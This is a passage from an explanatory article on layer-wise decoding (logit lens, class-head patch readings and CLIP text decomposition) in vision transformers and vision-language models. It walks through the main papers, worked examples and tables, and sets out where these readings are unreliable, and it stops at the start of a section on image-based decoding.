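# Layer-wise decoding in vision transformers and vision-language models

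## How can a picture be read out as words, layer by layer?

Layer-wise decoding is a technique for inspecting the inside of neural networks that process images. Most of these networks are transformers, which turn an input into lists of numbers (vectors) and revise them over a few dozen steps called layers. The model normally converts only the end result into something a person can read, either a class name such as "zebra" or the next word of an answer. Layer-wise decoding applies the model's own output step early, to the vector for one small square of the picture at one intermediate layer. This gives a class name or a word for that square at that layer.

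Researchers have used layer-wise decoding on image classifiers, on image encoders (networks that turn a picture into vectors for other programs) and on vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model so that a user can ask questions about a picture. The method appeals to them partly because its basic form needs no training and each reading takes little more than one matrix multiplication. It may also help to diagnose errors. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues point out in *Encoded but Unused* (2026) that when a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, the wrong answer alone does not show whether the colour was missing from the model's internal vectors or was there and went unused. Reading the intermediate layers might help to settle such cases, though researchers still disagree about how far the readings can be trusted.

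### Patches, layers and the class token

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard image transformer, which applies a text architecture to pictures almost unchanged. This vision transformer cuts a picture of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of D numbers, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch vectors. The class token corresponds to no part of the picture and starts out the same for every image.

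Each layer then updates the vector at every position. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there, and hidden states at patch positions inside a classifier or encoder go by the name of patch tokens. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, computes a set of weights over all positions for each position in turn, and adds up transformed copies of their vectors according to those weights. This is how information moves across the picture. The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the old vector; each adds its output to it:

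new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

This "residual" addition makes early decoding possible. The vector has D numbers at every layer, so a state from layer 5 is the right size for a matrix built for the final layer. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the states may also use roughly the same coordinate system throughout, though the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

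To classify a picture, the model takes the class token after the last layer, normalises it, and multiplies it by the class head, a matrix with one row per class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. It does not use the final vectors at the patch positions in this step.

### One picture through LLaVA-1.5

Much of the work on vision-language models uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It consists of the image encoder CLIP, a small adapter, and the language model Vicuna, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) trace the path of an image through the model in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*.

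Software first crops the picture to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP then divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels a side. CLIP's developers trained it alongside a text transformer so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors, and it has no class head. This version has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and it produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. Each patch can attend to every other patch, so the vector for the top-left patch can already hold information from the bottom-right corner.

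Next, a two-layer network called the adapter converts each of the 576 vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors, which is 5,120 numbers in the 13-billion-parameter version (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The first LLaVA used a single matrix for this step. The adapter's outputs are called visual tokens, and so are their later hidden states inside the language model. The 576 visual tokens keep the original order, so each one corresponds to a known square of the picture.

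The language model splits text into entries of its vocabulary, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. Visual tokens skip this lookup because they don't correspond to vocabulary entries, and their vectors need not resemble any word's. They go before the user's question, and the whole sequence passes through the language model's layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model outputs a word or piece of a word, appends it to the input and runs again.

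### The logit lens

The unembedding step gives a prediction at every position, even though a chat program only needs the one at the end, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, their account of these tools for non-experts. The logit lens applies the step at every layer as well. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 on GPT-2, a text-only language model, whose readings move layer by layer towards the final answer. With h for the hidden state and W for the unembedding matrix (one row per vocabulary entry), the formula is:

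scores = W · Norm(h)

Norm is the model's own final normalisation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers the two common versions with one expression:

Norm(h) = g ⊙ Ph / σ(h) + b

Here σ(h) is a single number that measures the size of the vector, g holds a learned multiplier for each coordinate (⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication), P subtracts the mean, and b is a learned offset. RMSNorm, the variant Vicuna uses, drops the mean subtraction and the offset, and its σ(h) is the square root of the average squared coordinate.

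Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that the logit lens leaves out what later layers add. Because each layer only adds to its input, the model's final scores equal W · Norm(h + everything the later layers add). The logit lens sets that second term to zero, so its reading is the output the model would give if all its remaining layers contributed nothing, rather than a forecast of the model's actual output.

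In a toy example, hidden states have three numbers, the vocabulary has four words, and a visual token covers a dog on a lawn. The token's state is (1, 1, 5) after an early layer. The layers between it and a late layer add (6, 4, −4), which makes the state (7, 5, 1). RMSNorm, with every multiplier set to 1, divides each state by the square root of the average of its squares. The early state's squares sum to 27 and average 9, so dividing by 3 gives (0.33, 0.33, 1.67). For the late state the divisor is 5, which gives (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). A word's score comes from multiplying each number in its row by the matching normalised number and adding the products. For "dog", with row (2, 1, 0), the score is 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0.33 = 1.0 after the early layer and 2 × 1.4 + 1 × 1.0 = 3.8 after the late one.

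| Word | Row of W | Early score | Early probability | Early rank | Late score | Late probability | Late rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 6% | 4 | 3.80 | 90% | 1 |
| grass | (0, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 18% | 2 | 1.20 | 7% | 2 |
| blue | (−1, 0, 1) | 1.33 | 9% | 3 | −1.20 | 1% | 4 |
| the | (0, 0, 2) | 3.33 | 67% | 1 | 0.40 | 3% | 3 |

Papers report such a table in different ways. Neo and colleagues give the top word, which here changes from "the" to "dog". The top word is easy to print over an image, but reporting it alone leaves out "grass", which is second at both layers. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024), track the probability of the word for a chosen object, which for "dog" rises from 6% to 90%. If the object's name is split across several vocabulary entries, they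 use the highest probability among them. Veikherman and colleagues use the word's rank, counting from 1 for the highest score, so "dog" moves from 4 to 1. Rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are, but it can reveal weak signals, because in a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, a word ranked 50th is far above chance even if its probability is close to zero.

The normalisation affects these measures unequally. Without it, the early probability of "dog" in the example drops from 6% to about 0.1%, and the late one rises from 90% to more than 99.99%. The ranks stay the same, because dividing all the scores by one positive number cannot reorder them. Learned multipliers can change the ranks, however. If the multiplier on the third coordinate were 0.2 instead of 1, the top word at the early layer would be "dog" instead of "the".

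Papers differ on whether their formulas include the normalisation. Belrose and colleagues include it, while Neo and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues write only the multiplication by W. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) also writes only the multiplication, with the class head in place of W. The three papers that leave the normalisation out also omit it from their formulas for the model's ordinary output, where the step does take place, so the omission may be shorthand. Anyone comparing probabilities across papers would have to check the code.

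### Why image positions need not be readable

There was little reason to expect image positions to decode into sensible words. Vilas and colleagues note that training a standard classifier passes only the last layer's class token through the class head. Patch tokens have to hold information that the class token can collect through attention, but they can hold it in any form. The vector for a patch of zebra stripes could therefore be useful to the classifier and still score near zero on "zebra".

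Vision-language models have a similar gap. The usual explanation for why the lens works on text is that training makes a language model predict the next word at every position, so each hidden state moves step by step towards the unembedding row of some word. Visual tokens get no such training. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the original LLaVA paper, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) compute the training loss only on the words of the answer. They first train the adapter alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and the language model frozen, and then update the adapter and the language model together on conversations about images. Image positions have no correct next word in either stage, and it is hard to say what one would be, since an image patch is usually followed by another patch.

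Training puts indirect pressure on visual tokens to match words. Errors in the answer adjust the adapter through the attention that links answer words to visual tokens, and the language model's layers have already been trained on text. Only experiments could show whether this was enough to make a visual token over a dog score high on "dog". Vilas and colleagues found that many patch tokens rank the correct class first, and Neo and colleagues found object names at the matching positions in LLaVA's later layers, a result they call surprising.

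The logit lens also failed to produce plausible predictions for several language models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, as Belrose and colleagues found. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top word was often the input word. To address these failures, their tuned lens applies a trained correction to each layer's states before unembedding. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) identify a limitation in the logit lens's design, which compares every layer's states with the same fixed set of output vectors and tends to work best near the output. Failure to read words from an early layer is therefore only weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

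### What a visual token can depend on

In the language model, unlike in CLIP, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this with a causal mask, a table of numbers that it adds to the raw attention scores before softmax turns them into weights. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) writes the entry for position i attending to position j as 0 if j ≤ i and −∞ otherwise. After softmax, the −∞ entries give weights of exactly zero.

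If the image comes before the question, the visual tokens cannot depend on the question at any layer, because every word of it comes after them. Replacing "What colour is the car?" with "Is there a dog?" would leave all 18,432 readings (576 positions at 32 layers) unchanged. Veikherman and colleagues state that most current vision-language models use this order, and conclude that the hidden states of visual tokens encode only information from the image. But those states can also reflect any text that precedes the image, such as the system message that begins many prompts.

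Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues measured the effect in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model. They compared the hidden states at image positions with those the model computes for the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question after the image, the average was 0.91, and they attribute the small difference to the system message. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 at the most affected patches. The decoded words also changed. When a question about an adult chasing a child preceded the picture, patches that had decoded to "boy" and "running" instead decoded to "ahead" and "chase".

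To interpret a word decoded from an image patch, we need to know whether the question came before or after the image in the prompt. The user's wording may have influenced the word only if the question came first. LLaVA's original training placed the first question before or after the image at random.

The mask also applies among the visual tokens. Inside the language model, the first of the 576 cannot receive information from the other 575, although CLIP has already mixed information across the whole picture. If the top-left visual token decodes to an object that appears only at the bottom of the image, either the information came through CLIP or the word is a guess from context.

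## What do image patches show through a classifier's own class head?

Vilas and colleagues applied the class head to every patch token and the class token after every layer, and counted how often the correct class ranked first. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply the logit lens to vision transformers. Later studies of classifiers mostly extend their method or dispute how widely it works.

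### Scoring a patch

Vilas and colleagues measure a patch by the rank of the correct class. The class head gives the patch one score per class, and their measure, class identifiability, depends on how many classes beat the correct one:

class identifiability = 1 − (classes scoring higher than the correct one) / (all classes)

If the correct class ranks fifth out of 1,000, four classes score higher and the result is 1 − 4/1000 = 0.996. If it ranks first, the result is exactly 1. The result can be high even when many classes outrank the correct one. At 0.9, a hundred still do, and a patch whose scores were unrelated to the image would average about 0.5. The stricter figure is the share of patch tokens that reach exactly 1, which would be about 0.1% by chance with 1,000 classes.

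Vilas and colleagues studied seven classifiers. They randomly sampled five validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection in which annotators have outlined the objects. The table gives their results for the last layer.

| Classifier | Distinguishing feature | Patches that rank the correct class first | Images with at least one such patch | Classifier's accuracy |
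|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 layers, 16-pixel patches | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | Better labels in pre-training | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR100 | Only 100 classes | 90.35% | not given | not given |
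| GAP | Averages patch tokens, no class token | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

All seven results are far above chance. The 90.35% is not comparable with the rest because that model has a tenth as many classes. The Refinement model also differs, because its extra module is designed to push its tokens towards the classes. Without these two, the ordinary 1,000-class models range from roughly 52% to 79%.

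In all six classifiers for which both figures are available, the class head labels at least one patch correctly in more images than the model classifies correctly. Vilas and colleagues conclude that some misclassified images still have patches that hold the right class. The test is lenient because a 224×224-pixel image has 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and only one has to be right. Still, 196 independent random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one only about 18% of the time, and the trained models also did much better than untrained ones.

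Average class identifiability rises through the layers in all seven models for both class and patch tokens, and it varies more among the patches. Two later studies follow the class token alone. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* that in ViT-L/16 the top-ranked class tends to become fixed first, then the second-ranked class at a later layer, and so on down to the fifth. They found a similar order in an untrained language model, so part of the pattern may come from the architecture rather than training.

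In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the same reading to study fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred pictures, which raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Among pictures where the correct class ranked first at some layer, it reached first place at an earlier layer than in the original model. Training on noisy pictures had a similar but smaller effect.

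### One label for each patch

In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph and Nanda (2024) draw an emoji over each patch for its top class. This shows where in the picture the correct patches are, which percentages don't. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches were classified as cat and the toilet's patches as toilet.

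This is surprising, as Joseph notes, because training rewards the model only for predicting one class per picture, not for identifying what each part shows. An experiment in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) suggests that one label per picture can be enough for a model to learn this. Karjauv generated pictures containing three to five geometric symbols and labelled each picture with one of them, picked at random. Models that average their patch vectors, trained from scratch on these pictures, reached about 26% accuracy, which is the most a model could achieve by recognising every symbol and guessing which one was the label. Karjauv then applied the class head to single cells of the grid. In a convolutional network, an older design that slides small filters across the image, 94% of the cells on a symbol were classified as a symbol that was in the picture. The figure for a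 small vision transformer was 63%, which Karjauv links to its light training.

The emoji lens also gives a label at each layer. Before layer 9 it labelled the cat as a dog, and one layer later as a cat. The model may have recognised an animal first and the species afterwards, which is roughly how Joseph describes it, or it may have first mistaken the cat for a dog. One picture can't separate these explanations, because ImageNet has no "animal" class and a hidden state that held only "furry animal" would also be decoded as some particular animal.

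Other labels were plainly wrong. The lens labeled a group of children "abaya", which Joseph suggests may be because of their ethnicity, and the middle of a green apple "bagel". She attributes the first error partly to the class list, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes have to cover everything a camera might see and none of them is for children. The class list doesn't explain the bagel error as well, because ImageNet has a class for green apples (Granny Smith). Even a correct label can leave out other concepts the patch might represent. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird", but the class head can return only "goldfinch" of these. Karjauv points out that there is also no class for background, so every patch of empty sky gets the name of some object. Dropping low-confidence labels removes some of these errors, but others have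 high confidence.

Joseph's evidence is a few pictures, and she didn't score how closely the labels follow the objects' outlines. She left two obvious checks as open problems: whether a tuned lens would agree with the plain one, and whether adding register tokens, which affect high-norm tokens, would change the maps.

The software behind the display has since grown into a general toolkit. *Prisma* (2025) describes a version that supports more than 75 image and video transformers. It includes the logit lens, attention displays, and over 80 trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into many separate features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues caution in the paper that vision models have no standard dictionary like a language model's vocabulary, and that image representations often need other kinds of decoding, such as measuring their similarity to text.

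### Where a patch gets its class information

"Zebra" might be the top-ranked class for a patch token because the patch shows stripes, or because the token has received information from elsewhere in the picture. Vilas and colleagues tested these explanations on ViT-B/32, the simplest of their models, by blocking possible sources of information one at a time.

They first set all attention weights between different patches to zero, so no information could pass between patches. The share of patches for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance. They concluded that the class cannot be identified from a patch processed in isolation. This seems right, as a 32-pixel square of brown fur could belong to dozens of animals. However, some of the drop may have occurred because the later layers had never received states like these in training.

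The patches build up the class among themselves rather than copying it from the class token. When Vilas and colleagues cut the attention between the patches and the class token, the patches' rate did not change.

They then used the outlines in ImageNet-S to separate patches on the object from patches on its surroundings. Object patches reach the correct class earlier and more often, but by the deeper layers the surrounding patches score highly too. To find out why, Vilas and colleagues deleted one group from the input and measured the other:

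| Patches measured | Full picture | After deleting the other group |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% (surroundings deleted) |
| On the surroundings | 56.24% | 38.68% (object deleted) |

The surroundings help the model to recognise the object. The second row matters more for reading a patch map, because over a third of the grassland patches still rank "zebra" first with the zebra gone. The drop from 56.24% to 38.68% suggests that some surrounding patches had been getting the class from the object through attention. The remaining 38.68% must come from context that the model associates with the class. Vilas and colleagues think this context has become part of the class head's row for "zebra", and they connect it with earlier findings that convolutional networks can name an object from the background alone and fail when the background is unusual.

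Karjauv found the same two sources in different transformers, Swin and MaxViT, by painting over the object instead of deleting its patches. In about 90% of the original pictures, at least one background cell was classified as the object. With the object hidden, this fell to 36% for Swin and 38% for MaxViT. In three convolutional networks, where information spreads less freely across the picture, it fell from 35–55% to 25–35%.

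Even the figures for hidden objects may be too high, because painting over an object can itself change the readings. In one picture of a garden spider on its web, the background patches were decoded as "spider web", even after an image generator had replaced the spider with more web. But when Karjauv put the blank mask on either version, with or without the spider, some web patches switched to "garden spider". Karjauv presents this as a preliminary observation and does not settle on a cause. Deleting patches, as Vilas and colleagues did, avoids the mask but still leaves a kind of gap that was absent from the model's training.

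A patch's label is therefore weak evidence of what that patch shows. In these models, a "zebra" label on a patch of grass often means only that the model has detected a zebra somewhere in the image or predicts that there is one.

### How the layers add the class

The class head can also decode what attention and the feed-forward network each add to a patch token. Vilas and colleagues used this to find out which of the two adds class information, and at which layers.

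One of their measures is the share of tokens for which an attention or feed-forward block's output scores the correct class higher than its input did. Attention was above chance on this measure in at least some layers of every model. The feed-forward networks were below chance in most layers, then peaked around the second-to-last one. This peak makes sense because the second-to-last feed-forward network is the last one whose changes to the patches can affect the answer. In the final layer, the class token collects information from the patches before the feed-forward network runs. The one exception, the GAP model, supports this explanation. It averages its final patch tokens to get its answer, so its last feed-forward network can still affect the output, and that network had the most influence on the patches.

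To see what a feed-forward network adds, Vilas and colleagues borrowed an idea from work on language models. The network consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function (GELU) between them:

output = GELU(x · W_in) · W_out

Each column of W_in, called a key, measures how strongly some pattern is present in the hidden state x. Each key has a matching row in W_out, called a value, which the network adds to the state in proportion to that strength. Multiplying a value by the class head shows which classes it promotes. In layer 11 of ViT-B/32, one value's top classes were racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. The top classes for another were harvestman, spider web and three kinds of spider. This second value may help explain why spiders and webs were so easily confused in Karjauv's picture, although he used a different method and did not trace the cause.

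Attention also has keys and values, but its keys respond to patterns at all positions, weighted by attention. In the deeper layers, both attention and the feed-forward networks contain values that match particular classes better than an untrained model's values do, with the best matches in the feed-forward networks. Attention promotes classes more weakly, but it starts earlier and generally does so in more patches. It also blends its values more. In the second-to-last feed-forward network, the top class of the combined output matched the top class of one of the five most active values in 50% to 70% of cases. The top class of attention's output usually matched none of the top classes of its five most active values.

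These matches seem to be related to accuracy. Vilas and colleagues counted how often the values paired with a patch's five most active keys promoted the correct class. In the second-to-last feed-forward network, this happened significantly more often for images the model classified correctly than for those it got wrong. The GAP model was again the exception, and made little use of such values anywhere. The result is a correlation, and they did not edit the values to see whether accuracy would change.

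### Does a patch's reading predict its importance?

A patch can hold the class without having any effect on the answer. To estimate the effect, Vilas and colleagues turn to a different calculation, which uses the class token's reading and asks how each patch could improve it. For one picture, one layer and a class of interest, the method has three steps:

1. Apply the class head to the class token after that layer, and compute the loss L, which is smaller when the chosen class is more probable.
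2. For each patch i, compute how L would change if the class token paid slightly more attention to that patch. This is the derivative ∂L/∂aᵢ, where aᵢ is the attention weight.
3. Reverse the sign, so that the importance of patch i is −∂L/∂aᵢ.

A patch with high importance would push the class token towards the chosen class if it received more attention. The importance scores can be plotted over the image as a heatmap for each layer and each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations), and adding these heatmaps up gives one map for the whole model. The user can choose any class, including a wrong one. Vilas and colleagues show an image of an impala that the model misclassified as an ibex, and compare the areas that favour each animal.

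They checked the combined maps by removing patches from the input in order of importance and measuring accuracy as they went. If a map is right, accuracy should fall slowly when the least important patches are removed first and quickly when the most important are. An established relevance-mapping method did slightly better on both tests. With the least important patches removed first, average accuracy was 83.63% for the new maps and 84.54% for the established ones. With the most important removed first, where lower is better, it was 41.28% and 39.29%. The model still kept its accuracy after losing up to 60% of the patches that the new maps ranked least important.

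The most common alternative to the class head is a linear probe, a new classifier trained on the hidden states. A probe can adapt to the form information takes at each layer, so it should decode more. Vilas and colleagues trained a separate probe for every position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten pictures per class. In some inner layers, the probes named the correct class more often than the class head did. But when the researchers removed patches in the order of the probes' scores, the order did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's answer. They take this as support for an older criticism that probes may pick up information the model does not use.

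I would put less weight on this comparison than they do.

 

The probes' scores describe what each patch contains, while the class-head test used gradient heatmaps, which are designed to measure a patch's influence on the answer. A like-for-like test would have removed patches in order of their class identifiability. The experiment shows that decodable information can be irrelevant to the answer, but not whether plain class-head readings predict relevance any better than probes do. The class head has a clearer advantage in needing no training, whereas training one probe per position and layer requires 600 probes for a 224-pixel image.

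### Classifiers that average their patches

In one type of classifier, simple arithmetic ties the patch readings to the answer. Many modern classifiers have no class token. They average the final vectors over the whole grid and apply the class head to the average. If the class head is a single linear layer, as Karjauv shows, the order of these two steps makes no difference:

image score = average over all cells of (class head applied to the cell)

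Each cell's score is then its share of the result. Averaging can also make the model miss a small object. Suppose a picture has four cells, and "garden spider" scores 9, 1, 1 and 1 in them while "spider web" scores 2, 4, 4 and 4. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the model predicts "spider web", even though the cell with the spider in it favours "garden spider" 9 to 2.

Karjauv thinks that many real errors arise this way. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, MaxViT gets only 23.3% right, but the correct class is the top reading of at least one cell in 56.9% of the pictures. For the convolutional network EfficientNet, the figures are 3.8% and 30.6%. These results, like the similar one from Vilas and colleagues, would be more informative if we knew how often a wrong but plausible class also turns up in some cell. If that is common, nobody could use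 the grid to correct the classifier's answer without already knowing the right one.

On ordinary ImageNet pictures, 75% of the cells on the object gave the correct class in Swin and 77% in MaxViT, similar to the rates that Vilas and colleagues report. The three convolutional networks ranged from 34% to 58%. Even when a model's answer is exactly the average over its cells, individual cells can be wrong as long as others make up for them. This may be why the GAP model has the lowest rate in the first table above, despite being the only one of the seven whose output is computed from its patch tokens.

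### Classifiers with inverted maps

Classifiers with a class token have no such link. There is also some reason to doubt that a class head fitted to the class token suits the patches. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that class and patch tokens diverge inside the model, and that the normalisation step before attention brings their similarity close to zero.

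Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, ran the broadest test so far of whether these readings are reliable. For each picture, they took the class head's score for the correct class at every patch and compared the average over the object with the average over the background. They call a model aligned if the object's average is higher in at least two thirds of the pictures, and inverted if it is higher in fewer than one third. For most models they decoded the second-to-last layer, because training does not directly constrain the patch tokens that the last layer outputs.

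Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, most of them with figures above 90%. Four were inverted, and two fell in between. The table shows how much the result can differ between closely related models.

| Classifier | Pictures where the object outscores the background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
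| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, but the second was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can shift slightly without changing the loss much. The second model is slightly more accurate, but its map is inverted, with the elephant's patches scoring lower for "elephant" than the sky does. DeiT-B and DeiT-S belong to the same model family and differ mainly in size. DINOv2-L is an encoder trained without labels and given a class head later. In its second-to-last layer, the scores are inverted for animals and barely separate other objects from the background.

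Schaffer and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the inverted maps. In the inverted models, object and background patches have vectors of similar length, and the maps stay inverted when the score depends only on a vector's direction. Register tokens don't explain the difference either, since DINOv2 models can be aligned with or without them. Every model stayed in the same group when the last layer was used instead of the second-to-last. In the early layers of ViT-B/16, the scores did not separate object from background.

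The newer results are compatible with those of Vilas and colleagues. Versions of four of their seven models are among the 25, and all four are aligned, at 97.5% or more. The two studies also measure different things, because a patch can score higher than the background for "elephant" and still rank another class first. But Vilas and colleagues happened to choose models on which the method works, and the newer results undermine the assumption that their findings carry over to any vision transformer.

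It is still unclear why a given model ends up in one group rather than another. Schaffer and colleagues trained 198 small classifiers on artificial pictures, each with a random patch as the "object" on a background of noise. Most models were aligned when the object varied less than the noise, and they tended to be inverted when it varied more. But models with the same data and settings sometimes ended up in different groups because their training started from different random seeds.

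They also proved that a perfect classifier can have either kind of map. Their proof uses a one-layer transformer in which the class token collects the patches' contents multiplied by a number α. In a simplified example, suppose the class token needs to receive +3 as evidence for "dog". The dog's patch can store +3 if α = 1 or −3 if α = −1, since multiplying by α gives +3 either way. The classifier gives the same answer in both cases, but the class head reads the patch as strongly for "dog" in the first and strongly against it in the second. If α is very large, the patch needs to store almost nothing, and the map goes blank. In the theorem, the model's outputs are identical for every positive α and for every α of −1 or below.

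Training only rewards correct outputs, so it doesn't favor any of these solutions over the others. The toy model is far simpler than a real classifier, so we can't use it to predict which solution a real one will reach, but it does show that high accuracy is no evidence against an inverted patch map. Before using the class head on a new classifier, one would have to check it on images where the object's position is known.

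## Can image encoders without a class head be decoded?

The readings in the previous section all relied on a class head, but most image encoders in vision-language models don't have one. CLIP outputs a vector to be compared with caption vectors. DINO-type encoders learn from pictures alone, so nothing in the network connects their vectors to words. Researchers have instead used CLIP's own text vectors, an image generator, or the output matrix of an attached language model in place of the class head.

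### Captions in place of classes

CLIP comes close to having a class head. It normalises the class token after the last layer and multiplies it by a learned matrix P to get the image vector. Its text transformer turns any phrase into a vector with the same number of dimensions. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The text vectors act like the rows of a class head, and users can add a row for any other phrase, such as "sepia-toned photograph".

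As with a class head, training applies P only to the final class token. The obvious lens, which applies P and the text vectors to earlier states, would therefore use P on states it wasn't trained on. *From What to How* (2025) makes the stronger claim that CLIP's vision transformer lacks interpretable intermediate representations.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, got around this by taking the final vector apart. Each layer adds its output to the class token, so the image vector is a sum:

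image vector = P · (initial class token) + Σ P · (attention outputs) + Σ P · (feed-forward outputs)

The sums run over all layers and include only what each layer writes into the class token. For the final normalisation, they use the mean and spread of the complete final vector, so the terms still add up exactly. They then split each attention term by head and by position. For patch i, the contribution through one head is

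c = P · (a · V · z)

where z is the patch's state before the layer, V is the head's matrix, and a is the attention weight that the class token gives to the patch. Every c lies in the space that CLIP's images and captions share, so it can be compared with any phrase.

### How a contribution differs from the content of a state

Unlike the logit lens, this decomposition measures only direct effects on the output. Suppose an early feed-forward network detects fur and writes that into a patch token. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the patch token to write evidence for "dog" into the class token. The decomposition attributes all of this evidence to the head and the patch and none to the feed-forward network, even though the head depended on the network's output. Gandelsman and colleagues list the omission of indirect effects as a limitation. A patch token may also hold information that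 no head passes to the class token. That information contributes nothing to the output, but a good lens on the patch would still show it.

The two approaches are closely related for the class token. If we hold the normalisation fixed, applying P to the class token after layer 10 gives the sum of all contributions up to layer 10. So if we know which layers contribute, we can guess where a text readout of the class token would start to work.

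To find those layers, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, which removes anything specific to one image. Across the three CLIP models they tested, replacing every feed-forward contribution lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points (from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14). Replacing the attention contributions of all but the last four layers also made little difference, but accuracy collapsed once the last four were replaced too.

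In the 24-layer ViT-L, then, a text readout of the class token might show little about the image before layer 21. The test doesn't quite prove this, because early contributions could be informative but duplicate later ones. It also doesn't measure how much information the patch tokens hold at that depth.

### Finding words for attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used the text vectors to work out what each late attention head writes. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from a head's contributions for many pictures and a pool of 3,498 descriptions, most of them generated by ChatGPT. It has four steps:

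1. For each description, measure how much the head's contributions vary along that description's text vector.
2. Keep the description with the most variation.
3. Remove its direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, so that the next choice adds something new.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

Some heads specialised. For one head in ViT-L, the top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads had descriptions of colours, numbers of objects, or places, such as "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea". The model still reached 72.77% accuracy with 60 descriptions per head and averages in place of everything outside the last four attention layers, so words can describe many of the variations that matter for classification. But not every head had a clear theme, and TextSpan can't identify a property that is missing from its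 pool of descriptions.

A better test of the labels is whether they predict the effect of removing a head. The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify waterbirds shown on land. The researchers chose the heads with location-related descriptions and replaced their contributions with averages. The table gives the original accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, and the change in percentage points after each removal.

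| Model | Original accuracy | Change without location heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 | −0.2 |

The figures for random heads come from the best of five trials with ten heads each. In ViT-L, removing random heads gave 10 of the 25 points, so about 15 can be attributed to the labels. In the other two models, using the labels gave 5 to 6 points more than removing random heads.

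Adding up the same contributions by position gives one vector per patch. Comparing these vectors with the text "An image of a zebra" produces a heatmap of where the evidence for "zebra" entered the class token. On 4,276 annotated ImageNet pictures, these heatmaps correctly classified 75.21% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.27% for the best of six existing methods. As with class-head readings, though, a contribution from one position may describe something elsewhere in the picture.

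### Pictures instead of words

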